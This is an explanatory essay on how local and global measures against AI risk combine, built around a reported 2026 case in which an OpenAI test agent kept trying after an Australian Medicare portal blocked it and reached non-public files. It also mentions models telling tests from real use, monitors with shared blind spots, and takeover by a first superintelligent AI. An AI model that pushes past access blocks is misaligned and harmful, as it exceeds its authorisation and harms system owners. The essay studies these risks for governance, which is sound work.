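# Local and global solutions to AI risk: when they add up, when they conflict, and how to weigh them

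## What makes a solution local or global

A local solution to a risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is a technical fix or rule that applies to only some AI systems, developers or territories. A global solution covers every AI system able to cause the harm, wherever it is built. Most safeguards in use are local. A company restricts its own model, or a country writes a law for its own market, but harm that starts in one country can reach another.

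### The Medicare case

In June 2026 an AI agent from OpenAI, the US company that makes ChatGPT, opened non-public files on an Australian government website. An agent is an AI system that works through a task without a person directing each step. The site, the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, published figures from Medicare, Australia's universal health insurance. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* reports that OpenAI's research team had asked the agent to look into public spending on medicines as part of an internal test. The site blocked the agent repeatedly, but it kept trying until it reached areas closed to the public.

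OpenAI alone made every decision that mattered before the break-in: to run the test, to run it on the open internet, and to use an internal agent that lacked the usual safeguards of its public models. Nobody ordered the break-in itself. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that its models "took actions we did not intend".

The damage was small. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese later called the direct implications minor. According to Diario TI's *Un agente de OpenAI accedió sin autorización a un portal de Medicare*, the portal held aggregate statistics and was separate from the systems that process claims and payments. The work of responding still fell to the Australian authorities, who have switched off the old portal and are moving its public data elsewhere.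 Australia was not the only country involved. Digital Trends' *OpenAI’s AI agent couldn’t find the data it wanted* relays a New York Times account of four incidents in May and June, including attempts on a university library in New Mexico and on the website Data USA.

Australia learned of the breach nearly three months after it happened. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the dates from emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament. The breach happened early on 19 June, Australian time (Albanese gives 18 June). OpenAI's security team had documented it by 12 August, after reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". On 10 September the company emailed Services Australia, which runs Medicare, at an address for tip-offs from the public. Agency staff found the message a day and a half later, and the prime minister's office learned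 of the breach nine days after the email.

OpenAI gave notice 84 days after 18 June. It had known about the breach for at least 29 of those days without telling the Australian government, and had not yet found it for the other 55 at most. OpenAI had no clear duty to notify the government. Jose reported for Reuters, in *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*, that OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged to the Australian parliament in October that notification was at their discretion.

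### Which Australian rule could have prevented it

Australia already has an offence of unauthorised access to restricted data, but a lawyer in Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026) says it fits AI agents poorly. The home affairs minister, Tony Burke, had a similar gap in mind when he said nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded". It is unsettled whether OpenAI committed an offence, and Albanese avoided a direct answer, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). A summary on a news aggregator, HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, states that the agent broke no current law. It also states that the federal police opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, which doesn't show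 whether the agent broke the law.

In November the government accepted 18 recommendations from a rapid review of the incident. News reports announced compulsory reporting, but the recommendation, which Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes, is only that the government "consider" it. The government plans to go further, with a bill in 2027 and a regulator that can penalise companies that fail to notify it rapidly. But a duty to report would not have prevented anything in June. If the deadline runs from when the company learns of a breach, the duty could have shortened the last month of silence but not the two months before it.

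A proposed "failure to prevent" offence comes closer. It would make a company criminally liable if its model did harm and the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent it. This would give the company a reason to restrain its agents before they do harm, but only if Australia can enforce the offence against a firm based in the United States.

Australia could enforce security rules for its own computers without anyone else's consent. Before the breach, the government had warned that frontier AI increases the risk from known vulnerabilities and legacy systems, in an advisory under the Protective Security Policy Framework, its security rulebook for its own agencies. iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI* explains that the advisory is mandatory for government entities and that the framework sets a standard for patching. The national auditor has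 faulted agencies on that standard in the past. The Medicare portal was an old system. Nobody has shown publicly that compliance would have kept the agent out, and the government has withheld the review's findings. Even so, these requirements are the best candidate for Australian rules that could have prevented the breach, because they needed nothing from OpenAI.

### Local by system, local by territory

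The candidates above are local in different senses. A solution is local by system when it covers one AI or one developer, as a limit that OpenAI sets on its own agents would. It is local by territory when it covers one city, state, country or bloc of countries such as the European Union.

A global solution has to be complete in both senses, but a measure can be wide in one and narrow in the other. OpenAI's safeguards cover a single developer, but they apply wherever its models are used. An Australian law on the sale of AI services could cover every developer in the world that sells to Australians, but it wouldn't protect customers in New Zealand.

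A global solution only has to cover everyone who could cause the harm in question. If only five companies can train a model capable of a certain kind of cyberattack, an agreement among those five is a global solution to that attack, even if thousands of smaller AI firms never sign it. If fifty companies can train such a model two years later, the same agreement becomes a local solution because it covers only five of them.

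The reach of a rule (who must obey it) is also distinct from the reach of its effects (who ends up better or worse off). The table gives an example of each combination; the two in the lower row are hypothetical.

| | Effects mostly in one place | Effects across borders |
|---|---|---|
| **Rule binds one developer or territory** | Australia requires its agencies to patch their own systems | OpenAI restrains its internal agents, which protects websites in Australia and New Mexico alike |
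| **Rule binds every relevant developer and territory** | All developers must notify the owner of any system that their agents break into; in a case like Medicare, one agency gains | All countries ban a type of AI that could cause a worldwide catastrophe |

A local rule with effects across borders is the protection that takes the least effort from people who didn't make it, but they can't secure it for themselves. Australia gains if OpenAI restrains its agents, but in June 2026 that was OpenAI's decision.

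### Spillovers, frontier developers and open-weight models

In economics, a spillover is a benefit or harm that a decision causes for people outside the group that made it. Spillovers matter because decision-makers tend to count only their own gains and losses.

Suppose a safeguard would cost a developer 10 units of money, time or lost capability (its safety cost) and prevent 30 units of expected harm. Of that harm, 4 units would fall on the developer, 5 on other people in its home country and 21 on people abroad. The developer compares 4 with 10 and declines. Its home government, if it counts only its own residents, compares 9 with 10 and doesn't require the safeguard. A body accountable to everyone would compare 30 with 10 and require it. If 2 units of the harm fell in the home country instead of abroad, the government would compare 11 with 10 and pass a law, which would also spare people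 abroad the remaining 19 units. Whether a national law is enough therefore depends on how much of the harm falls in the home country.

Much of the debate concerns frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models of their time, such as OpenAI and Anthropic. These companies reach new capabilities first, so their choices decide when a new risk appears, and for a while a rule that binds a few of them covers the whole risk. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts 12 companies that published or updated frontier safety frameworks in 2025. These frameworks describe how a company plans to manage risks as its models grow more capable. Most such efforts are voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to require some of these practices by law.

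Developers have less control over open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Weights, or parameters, are the numbers a model learns in training that determine how it responds. A company that keeps them on its own servers can monitor the model, change it, or turn it off. Once the company publishes them, anyone can run and alter the model, and nobody can recall it. OpenAI found the Medicare breach because it could search the records of its own runs. No company has such records for a model that strangers run on their own machines, so safeguards that rely on the developer's supervision stop working once the weights are published. Publication spreads benefits in the same way, since researchers and firms anywhere can study the model and build on it without asking permission.

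### Turchin, Denkenberger and Green's classification

Turchin, Denkenberger and Green (2019) survey AI safety proposals in *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem*. They define a local solution as one that affects only one AI. Their examples are alignment (giving an AI aims that agree with human ones) and boxing (confining an AI so that it cannot act on the outside world). A global solution affects any potential AI in the world. They observe that most earlier proposals explain how to make a particular AI safe but not how to stop somebody else from building a dangerous one.

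They sort global solutions by a single variable, the number of advanced AI systems that will eventually exist, and arrive at four groups.

In the first, governments prevent advanced AI by banning it or cutting off something it needs. Turchin and colleagues doubt that a ban can work in a divided world. An agency able to enforce one would amount to a world government for AI, and they expect support for it only after a spectacular accident. They also consider limiting scarce inputs, especially computer chip factories, of which they estimate there are about 200. They reject war and sabotage as impractical and morally unacceptable.

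The second group of solutions relies on a single AI. The first superintelligent system, meaning one far beyond human ability, prevents anyone from creating another. It might gain that position by force, commercial success or skilled negotiation. A milder version is the "AI Nanny", a worldwide control system that stops dangerous AI but does not improve itself. In their view, the main problem with using a first AI to take power is that the idea motivates people to militarise AI.

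In the third group, many AIs police one another. Together they are more intelligent than any single rogue system and can contain it, as an immune system contains a cancerous cell. *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem* lists demanding conditions for this: the AIs must find cooperation worthwhile and have some way to settle conflicts peacefully.

The fourth group puts humans inside the AI, for instance through brain implants or digital copies of human minds. There is then no separate machine whose aims could diverge from its makers' aims. But if the person at the core has aims that conflict with everyone else's, the original problem returns.

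Turchin and colleagues argue that a local solution that nobody can apply globally "cannot in itself determine the course of human history", because other AIs with other properties may appear. To become global, a local solution needs an external mechanism that spreads it to the rest of the world. One such mechanism is an international agreement. Another is dominance, in which the first AI built on the local solution becomes the only global power, or "singleton". They also discuss gentler routes, such as selling safety as a service, the way companies sell antivirus software.

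They add that not every local solution scales up ethically or safely, so developers should consider how a solution might spread before choosing it. For example, a method that makes an AI obey its owner completely may suit one careful laboratory, but if every government had it, it would work equally well for the worst of them.

The survey makes strong assumptions about the future. It uses "AI" to mean descendants of present systems that equal or surpass human intelligence, and it assumes that AI above the human level is possible this century and that the world's political structure will then be roughly what it is now. The transfer claim is most convincing under those assumptions, because if a single unsafe system could destroy everything, protection that covers nine systems out of ten is worth little. For smaller harms the claim is too strong. A well-patched portal keeps out an intruder whether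 or not other countries patch theirs, and the Medicare agent caused an international incident without superhuman intelligence. Dominance by a first system, unlike an agreement, also requires one AI to outpace all its rivals.

The survey's definitions also leave a gap between solutions for one AI and solutions for every AI. Most actual regulation falls into this gap. A national law, for example, covers many AIs but not all of them. The definition at the start of this section therefore counts territories as well as systems.

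### What coordination brings and what it costs

An agreement is the transfer mechanism that governments can work on now, and the first thing it produces is common knowledge. Bengio and colleagues wrote their assessment with guidance from more than 100 experts, including nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations. In a foreword, the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, argues that a shared understanding will build trust and enable adoption. This coordination is modest because the assessment recommends no specific policy and binds nobody.

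Coordination on rules carries more risk. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act too early may entrench measures that do not work, while those that wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. A single country faces this dilemma too, but mistakes in a common rule spread further and are harder to fix. If thirty countries choose separately, those that choose badly can copy the others, whereas a bad joint rule applies to all thirty until they negotiate a change. For example, models have become more likely to distinguish safety tests from real use, so a treaty that fixed today's tests as the world standard could lead to dangerous systems being certified as safe a few years later.

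Countries also want different things. In another foreword, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, ties AI safety to inclusion and to fair access to computing power and data. An agreement that had to satisfy India would therefore have to cover more than safety, and would take longer to reach.

Australia faces all of these difficulties in deciding how to respond to the Medicare breach. It can patch its own systems, but do many such local measures make everyone safe, or can one careless developer undo the work of the rest? Do strict rules in one country spread because companies would rather follow them everywhere, or do companies move their riskiest work elsewhere? What happens when a national rule conflicts with a state law or a treaty? Who should decide what, when the people who run a test, the people it harms and the people who could forbid it live under different governments?

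## How separate efforts combine into one result

The aggregation rule is the way separate efforts combine into one shared result, and it determines whether one careless developer can undo the work of the rest. Economists developed these rules to study public goods, which are benefits, such as clean air, that nobody can withhold from others and that one person can enjoy without leaving less for everyone else.

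Economists traditionally assumed that the amount of a public good is the sum of what everyone contributes. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, compared that rule with two others, in which only the smallest or only the largest contribution determines the result. The economist Scott Barrett later applied all three to goods that countries supply to the whole world, and added goods that exist only while every country refrains from something.

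### Five aggregation rules

In the table, x₁ to xₙ are the efforts of n companies or countries, and X is the shared result. In the last row, a is 1 for a party that takes the forbidden action and 0 for a party that refrains. The examples outside AI come from Barrett's classification, as reproduced by AI Impacts (2016), a research group that studies the future of AI. The threshold row is an addition to that classification.

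| Rule | Formula | Example outside AI | Example in AI | What one more unit of local effort is worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Sum** | X = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ | Cutting greenhouse gas emissions | Blocking AI-written scam messages | One unit, whoever makes it |
| **Minimum (weakest link)** | X = min(x₁, …, xₙ) | Eradicating a disease | Keeping a dangerous type of model away from thieves when several companies have one | One unit if the party doing least makes it, otherwise nothing |
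| **Maximum (best effort)** | X = max(x₁, …, xₙ) | Deflecting an asteroid | Discovering a reliable method of alignment | One unit if the party doing most makes it, otherwise nothing |
| **Threshold** | X = 1 if x₁ + … + xₙ ≥ T, otherwise 0 | Staying clear of a climate tipping point | Collecting enough incident reports to reveal a pattern | Everything if it completes the total T, otherwise nothing |
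| **Mutual restraint** | X = 1 if a₁ = … = aₙ = 0, otherwise 0 | Nuclear non-proliferation | Not training a type of model that nobody can control | Everything if all the others refrain, otherwise nothing |

Suppose three companies contribute 2, 5 and 9 units. The result is 16 under the sum rule, 2 under the minimum rule and 9 under the maximum rule. If the first company adds a unit, the results become 17, 3 and 9. If the third company adds it instead, they become 17, 2 and 10. If the second company adds it, the sum rises to 17 but the minimum and maximum don't change. That unit could still matter under a threshold rule that requires a total of 17.

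The same contrast appears between countries. Anomaly (2009), in a review of Barrett's *Why Cooperate?*, points out that Monaco's emissions are too small to matter much to the climate. But polio can survive in a single country and spread again from there.

Disease eradication combines two of the rules, a threshold within each country and a minimum across countries, as Barrett explains in *Global Disease Eradication*. Epidemiologists write R₀ for the average number of people whom one infected person infects when nobody is immune. Vaccination that protects a share p of the population reduces that number to (1 − p)R₀. The disease dies out locally once the number drops below one, so the critical share is p_c = 1 − 1/R₀. For polio, R₀ is about 6, so a country must immunise about five people in six, or 83%. Eradication requires every country to reach the critical share, which can be written as min(p₁,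 …, p_N) ≥ p_c. A country that raises its coverage from 85% to 95% brings eradication no closer if another country stays at 60%.

Thresholds can help cooperation when everyone knows where they are. *Collapse, social tipping dynamics, and framing climate change* explains that if a large emitter is confident that enough other countries will cut their emissions, its own cuts may be what prevents the catastrophe, so self-interest favours making them. When the threshold is uncertain, the problem becomes a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by not cooperating whatever the others do, although all would gain if all cooperated. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* compares two sets of experiments and suggests that uncertainty may have to shrink to somewhere between 30% and 10% of the threshold's value before people act together.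 Nobody can say nearly that precisely how capable an AI would have to be for developers to lose control of it, so a supposed red line may do little to unite them.

Mutual restraint resembles the weakest-link rule, since one violator is enough to spoil the result, but the violator can also gain power over those that refrained. A country that builds nuclear weapons gains this kind of power, while a country that neglects vaccination just saves some money.

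*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models a graded version for two AI firms. The danger rises with max(k₁, k₂) − s, where k₁ and k₂ are the firms' capabilities and s is a safety threshold, such as the state of alignment research, that advances at its own steady rate. If the firms have capabilities of 10 and 7 and the threshold is 6, the gap is 4. Stopping the second firm leaves the gap at 4, and the leader can still widen it. If the leader stops instead, the gap shrinks as the threshold rises, but only until the second firm passes 10.

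### Who has a reason to contribute

The aggregation rule also affects how much each party wants to contribute. Hirshleifer showed that public goods are less undersupplied under the weakest-link rule than under the sum rule, and more undersupplied under the best-effort rule.

Suppose a safeguard protects five developers only if all five adopt it. Each developer gives up 3 units by adopting it and gains 4 if everyone does. A developer that expects the other four to adopt it will adopt it too, because refusing would save 3 units but lose 4. Nobody can free-ride, meaning benefit from the safeguard while leaving its adoption to others. But if each developer expects at least one other to refuse, none will adopt it, and that outcome is also stable.

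Suppose a research finding costs 10 units to produce and is worth 4 to each of the five developers. Together they would gain 20, but no developer will spend 10 to gain 4, and each hopes that another will. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) tested the theory on people making choices in sequence in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, and the results strongly confirmed it.

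The favourable result for weakest links depends on the parties being alike. *System Reliability and Free Riding* (Varian) analyses computer systems whose reliability depends on several people's effort. Under the weakest-link rule, the participant with the lowest ratio of benefit to cost determines how reliable the system is for everyone. If costs vary, a larger group is more likely to include someone with high costs, so reliability falls as the group grows. If the fifth developer in the example had costs of 5 instead of 3, it would refuse, and the other four would lose their protection.

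Barrett also finds that as other countries vaccinate against a disease, the last country faces less risk of infection from abroad, so it gains less from eliminating the disease at home. It considers only its own benefit, even though its decision would complete eradication for everyone. Countries may therefore all agree that eradication is best and still need an enforceable agreement to achieve it. Something similar could happen with AI if most developers were so careful that incidents became rare and the last developer saw no problem.

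Varian also compares liability rules. Under strict liability, a party pays for harm however careful it was. This works badly in weakest-link cases, which need care from both parties, because a party that expects full compensation has little reason to take care. A negligence rule works better, because a court sets a standard of due care and only parties that fall below it pay. The "failure to prevent" offence proposed in Australia is similar, since a company could avoid liability by taking reasonable steps.

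### Ten developers and one shared risk

The formulas above treat effort as if it had certain effects. Safeguards usually change the probability of an accident instead. Suppose each developer i has a probability p_i of causing a disaster in a given year, that any one disaster harms everyone, and that the developers' failures are independent. The probability of at least one disaster is

P = 1 − Π(1 − p_i)

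where Π means that the terms (1 − p_i) for all developers are multiplied together. The product is the chance that nobody fails.

If ten developers each have a 1% risk, P is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6%. If nine of them halve their risk and the tenth does nothing, P falls by nearly half, to 5.4%.

Now suppose the tenth developer is reckless and its risk is 10%. The total is then 17.8%. If the other nine each halve their risk, the total falls to 14.0%. If only the tenth halves its risk, the total falls to 13.2%. Halving one reckless company's risk can therefore lower the total more than halving the risk of nine careful ones, though both lower it.

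These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured such probabilities for real developers. A problem that looks like a weakest-link problem can behave almost like a sum, because when risks are small, P is close to the total of the separate risks. Halving the risk from each of the nine developers removes 4.5 percentage points from that total and halving the tenth's removes 5, so the two results are close.

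Cutting one developer's risk lowers the total risk by the size of the cut multiplied by the chance that no other developer causes a disaster. If nine careful developers each have a 1% risk and a tenth has a 10% risk, a cut of one percentage point by a careful developer lowers the total by 0.83 points, and the same cut by the tenth lowers it by 0.91. If the tenth's risk were 90%, the other nine could halve theirs and lower the total by only 0.4 points, from 90.9% to 90.4%. Local effort therefore keeps most of its value unless another developer is almost certain to cause a disaster.

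### When failures share a cause

Independence is a strong assumption, because developers may share methods, data and software. In the extreme case, anything that would make a careful developer fail would also make every less careful developer fail. The probability of at least one disaster then equals the largest of the separate risks. For ten developers at 1% each, that is 1%, compared with 9.6% if the risks were independent.

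If the risks from ten actors are perfectly correlated, the total equals the largest single risk rather than nearly the sum, which makes this a weakest-link problem. The total is lower, but reducing one actor's risk may not change it. If each actor has a 1% risk and nine of them halve theirs, the total stays at 1%. If the tenth has a 10% risk, the total is 10%; it stays there when the other nine halve their risk and falls to 5% when the tenth does. Real cases probably lie between the near-sum and the weakest-link problem.

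*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that different models often give the same wrong answer. Sharing a provider or base architecture strengthens the correlation, but more accurate models have highly correlated errors even when they share neither. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no forecasting questions had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. Overlapping training data may partly explain these correlations. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) concludes that counting providers may overstate how diverse a set of models is.

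These studies measure wrong answers, which are very different from disasters. Whether a company has an accident also depends on its staff, its security and how it uses its models. The evidence gives reason to doubt full independence, but it doesn't provide a figure for the formula.

Correlated errors do the most harm where safety relies on backups. Suppose three AI monitors each miss 10% of dangerous actions, and one alarm is enough to stop an action. If the monitors err independently, all three miss only 0.1% of dangerous actions. If they have the same blind spots, all three miss the same 10%, and the second and third monitors add nothing. Little research examines such collective effects. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), a review of research on AI safety and AI ethics, found only six papers that connected the two fields on the question of whether individually safe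 systems are also safe together.

### How researchers have classified AI safety

AI Impacts applied Barrett's classification to superintelligence in 2016, assuming that governments would lead its development. It classed the technical problem of making a superintelligent system safe as a best-effort good, like asteroid defence. One country might have enough at stake to solve it alone, so governments would probably make a substantial attempt if they were not racing each other. AI Impacts considered the political problem harder. That problem would require mutual restraint, because countries would have to refrain from seizing the benefits for themselves. AI Impacts suggested that a shared understanding of the danger might support a taboo like the one against using nuclear weapons.

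Companies have led AI development instead. A company can earn money from a safety method that makes its product more reliable, so it may do some research that the simple theory predicts it would leave to others. Investors and competitors also push it to move faster.

*Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence* (de Neufville, 2021) summarises de Neufville's literature review with Seth Baum. They distinguish situations where individual and collective interests mostly align, such as agreeing on a common technical platform, from those where they diverge, such as a race to build advanced AI first. They also consider whether anyone can exclude others from a good, whether using it leaves less for others, and whether one actor can supply it or many must contribute. They find that regulation, private markets and community self-organisation can each solve some collective action problems, but none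 can solve them all.

In March 2025 a group convened around the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative and the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, applied three of the rules to AI safety in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues 2025). The paper treats common standards for safety assessment as a case of aggregate effort, because developers could move to places that don't take part. Its weakest-link case is basic safety capability and monitoring wherever anyone develops or deploys AI. Its best-effort case is a breakthrough in a field such as formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to show that a system meets its specification.

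Blomquist and colleagues have several doubts about calling AI safety a global public good. One is that the label may spread responsibility too widely, when a few companies and states create most of the risk and have the most power to reduce it. The example with the reckless tenth developer supports this worry. That company contributes 10 of the 19 percentage points of separate risk, and calling safety everybody's job would hide its large share.

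Safety work can also advance AI capabilities. Better methods for understanding how a model works internally, known as interpretability methods, may help people supervise models and build more powerful ones. Sharing these methods may give a rival state an advantage, so a state has a reason to keep them to itself.

The report also raises doubts about how the burdens would be shared. Companies may do less safety research if they must pay for it themselves but share the findings. This is a serious problem for best-effort goods, where the temptation to wait for others is already strongest. Developing countries may also fear that safety requirements will slow their access to AI. Climate negotiators faced a similar dispute and adopted the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities".

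Anomaly criticises Barrett for extending the concept of a public good to bans on therapeutic cloning and genetic enhancement, on which many people disagree or have no opinion. What people collectively want is different from what they should want according to a moral theory. Almost everyone wants to avoid an AI catastrophe, but people disagree about, for example, what a chatbot should say about religion. Both can be called AI safety, but the public-good argument is much stronger for the first.

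### Research, information, containment and restraint

"AI safety" covers several goods, and a single programme may have to supply all of them under different rules.

**Research findings** come closest to the best-effort rule, because one group's discovery can serve everyone. In practice the other groups' efforts also matter, since nobody knows in advance which group will succeed. If five groups each have an independent 20% chance of finding a method, the chance that at least one does so is 67%, and a sixth group raises it to 74%. The method must then be adopted, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) warns that developing better tools for managing risk does little by itself to promote the adoption of best practices. Adoption follows the weakest-link rule where one unprotected system can harm everyone.

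Some findings are also hard to share. Tests of whether a model can help build chemical or biological weapons may involve information sensitive for national security, as *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) notes. Companies or allied states may share such findings only among themselves, which makes the findings a club good, meaning a good that members can use freely but outsiders cannot.

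**Incident information** is closer to a sum. Each report of a new kind of failure helps other developers look for it in their own systems, though the tenth report of the same failure adds less than the first. There is also a threshold, because some patterns appear only after enough reports. The reports must also be comparable. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) observes that evaluators may reach different conclusions about the same model if they use different risk categories, benchmarks or red-team tasks (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave). Barrett puts this kind of problem in a separate category, coordination, in which countries benefit from doing the same thing, such as using the same standards for measuring time.

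**Containment of dangerous models** can be a strict weakest-link problem. If five companies have models that could help someone make a dangerous pathogen, a thief needs to steal only one, and a thief who can compare the companies' security will target the weakest. Better security at the other four then makes no difference. If thieves can't tell which company is weakest and attack at random, the probability formula applies, and better security at any company helps somewhat.

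**Restraint in training** is a case of mutual restraint. A company that holds back from training a model protects others only if everyone else able to train it also holds back, and each of them may gain by going ahead.

A company in the middle of the field can contribute much more to some of these goods than to others. If it slightly improves its security, that won't stop a thief who targets the weakest company, and if it slows down slightly, that won't hold back the leader. But if it promptly reports a new failure, everyone can use the report.

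### Is local action useless in a weakest-link problem?

Under the strict minimum formula, nobody gains from being more careful than the least careful party. Similarly, in Varian's model, a participant who knows that others will at most match its effort has no reason to do more than the one who cares least. This may seem to imply that local action is useless until the worst performer improves.

The conclusion holds when the worst performer has already failed irreversibly. For example, once someone publishes the weights of a dangerous model, other companies can't take it out of circulation by protecting equivalent models. In most other cases, the conclusion is too pessimistic.

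Local action can reduce the number of dangerous sources, as when the nine developers lowered the total from 9.6% to 5.4%, provided that their failures were independent. Smallpox is a real example. In *Control and Eradication*, Miller, Barrett and Henderson report that some 30 countries in Africa, Asia and South America stopped transmission with little international funding or support in the seven years before the World Health Organization (WHO) launched its intensified campaign in 1967. These countries couldn't eradicate the disease while it persisted elsewhere, but they left the campaign with fewer places to clear. Their gains could also be reversed, as when smallpox returned to Botswana from South Africa after Botswana had eliminated it.

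Local action also gains time. At a constant yearly risk P, the average wait for a disaster is 1/P years. If nine developers each have a yearly risk of 1% and a tenth has 10%, the average wait is 5.6 years. If the nine halve their risk, it rises to 7.2 years. The extra year and a half is useful if someone spends it finding a better safeguard or negotiating with the tenth developer, but less useful if more developers arrive in the meantime. Twenty developers at 0.5% each produce a total yearly risk of 9.5%, almost the same as ten at 1%.

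A careful party can also lead by example when others are willing to match it. In the five-developer case, everyone adopting the safeguard and nobody adopting it were both stable. Varian shows that if two parties act in sequence and the second can see what the first did, they reach the highest level of effort that both are willing to sustain. Visible local action can therefore overcome mutual distrust in a group, but it can't persuade a party that would lose more than it gains by taking part.

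If a party's costs exceed its benefit, the others can pay it to agree. In the version where the fifth developer has costs of 5 and a benefit of 4, it needs slightly more than 1 unit to agree. The other four together gain 4 units if it does, so they can cover the payment and still profit. Stronger parties therefore have a selfish reason to help a weak link. Anomaly makes the same point about states, arguing that when a shared good depends on every country, each has an interest in the stability of the others.

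Such payments can be an excellent investment, as they were in the campaign to eradicate smallpox. According to the Center for Global Development, a US think tank, international donors provided $98 million for the campaign from 1967 to 1979, and the countries where the disease was endemic provided $200 million. Every 26 days, the United States saves as much as it contributed in total, because it no longer has to vaccinate against smallpox or treat it.

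Yet the money for smallpox eradication was hard to raise. *The Smallpox Eradication Game* (Barrett 2007) puts the worldwide ratio of benefits to costs at more than 400 to 1; Barrett's earlier paper put it at about 90 to 1. Either estimate gave rich countries good reason to pay, but the WHO's members approved the initial budget by only two votes, and during the programme's first seven years all donors together gave less than $200,000 a year in cash. Each donor could hope that another would pay, and earlier failures to eradicate other diseases had made governments sceptical.

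Paying for safeguards works best when the weak link lacks money or skill. Smallpox persisted partly in countries that wanted to eliminate it but lacked the means. A small AI company with poor security may be in the same position and accept help from a larger one. But a company that expects to overtake its rivals by training a more dangerous model would want compensation for giving up that chance, and free security software wouldn't be enough.

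## Which technical fixes work without universal adoption

If a safeguard works without a reluctant developer's help, nobody has to pay or persuade that developer to cooperate. Some technical fixes protect whoever adopts them, others mainly protect outsiders, and a few protect nobody until every developer able to cause the harm has adopted them.

### Whom a fix protects

Hardening a hospital's network mainly protects the hospital. An intruder who wants patient records usually has to get through several machines first. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) describes the security firm Irregular's tests of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI (Z.ai). The model attacked simulated networks and completed three of 13 scenarios. It started from a foothold in one application, used that to reach internal services, then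 moved across several machines to extract the data.

A hospital can block a cyberattack at several steps. It can install fixes for known software flaws, move scanners and infusion pumps to a separate network from the office computers, and require a second proof of identity at login. If an attack needs ten steps to work, and each independently has a 90% chance of working, the whole attack succeeds about 35% of the time. If the separate network cuts the chance of one step to 20%, the attack succeeds about 8% of the time, whatever other hospitals do. Criminals may turn to an easier hospital, so the effect on others is uncertain.

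**Training a model to refuse dangerous requests** mostly protects people who have no dealings with its developer. The developer decides which requests are too dangerous, then trains the model on examples of them and on harmless requests that look similar, until it refuses only the dangerous ones. Testers then try to trick the model, and the developer trains it again on whatever got through. Developers of closed models can add classifiers, separate programs that scan requests and answers for signs of misuse. The developer pays for all of this and may lose customers whose legitimate requests the model refuses.

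The benefit of one model refusing harmful requests depends on whether the people it refuses can get the same help elsewhere. Suppose 100 people want help with a cyberattack, and 60 of them can get equally good help from another model. Refusing all 100 then stops at most 40 attacks. If every model of similar ability also refused, the refusals could stop all 100.

**Marking AI-written text** lets readers trust that unmarked text is human-written only if all capable developers do it. In one method, the model uses a secret key to split its vocabulary in half before each word, then favours one half. In 200 words of ordinary text, about 100 would come from the favoured half. Marked text might have 140, which almost never happens by chance, so a detector can recognise it. But if even one good model doesn't mark its text, forgers will choose that model, and readers can't infer from a missing mark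 that a person wrote the text.

### Safety cost and the need for agreement

Suppose a safeguard has a private benefit b for a developer and a safety cost c. Without outside pressure, the developer adopts it if

b > c

A law or agreement can add a penalty t for refusing the safeguard. The developer then adopts the safeguard if b + t > c.

Suppose five developers would get private benefits of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 units from adopting a safeguard. If the safeguard costs each of them 10 units, none adopts it, and a penalty for not adopting it must exceed 9 units to bring in all five. If researchers cut the cost to 4 units, three developers adopt it voluntarily, and a penalty slightly above 3 brings in the other two. At a cost of half a unit, all five adopt it without an agreement.

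Arbital's *Technical and social approaches to AI safety*, an essay by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, argues that technical solutions and social coordination can partly replace each other. Christiano calls a system safe if it applies its efforts as its users would want, and efficient if it is as cheap and effective as anything else people could build for the task. If a system is both safe and efficient, nobody has to coordinate to make others use it. Even a very inefficient safe system would be enough if everyone coordinated perfectly.

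Most cases fall in between. Christiano thinks society has a good chance of handling a 10% efficiency gap between safe and unsafe systems, but probably couldn't handle a tenfold gap. His reason is that returns compound. If safe investments grow by 7% a year and unsafe ones by 7.7%, the unsafe investors' wealth grows about 7% relative to everyone else's in a decade. If unsafe investments grow by 70% a year, their relative wealth grows about a hundredfold. Christiano himself estimates that a tenfold advantage would increase relative influence 30- to 1,000-fold per decade, so even a very small group of unsafe users would soon matter to the whole world.

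Much less coordination is needed if safe systems are only slightly less efficient than unsafe ones. Many researchers prefer to work on projects they think help people, which puts unsafe projects at a slight disadvantage. If that isn't enough, rules in the most efficient jurisdictions could make up the remaining difference without a worldwide treaty. Christiano concludes that researchers should aim to raise safe systems from 10% to 90% efficiency, which he values more than going from 1% to 10% or from 90% to 100%.

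He allows for one exception, in which the first developer of advanced AI could overtake the world in a week. A tenfold handicap would stretch this to ten weeks, which would matter only if a rival were close behind. He considers such a fast change unlikely. The 10% and tenfold thresholds are also his judgements, and the essay includes no measurements to support them.

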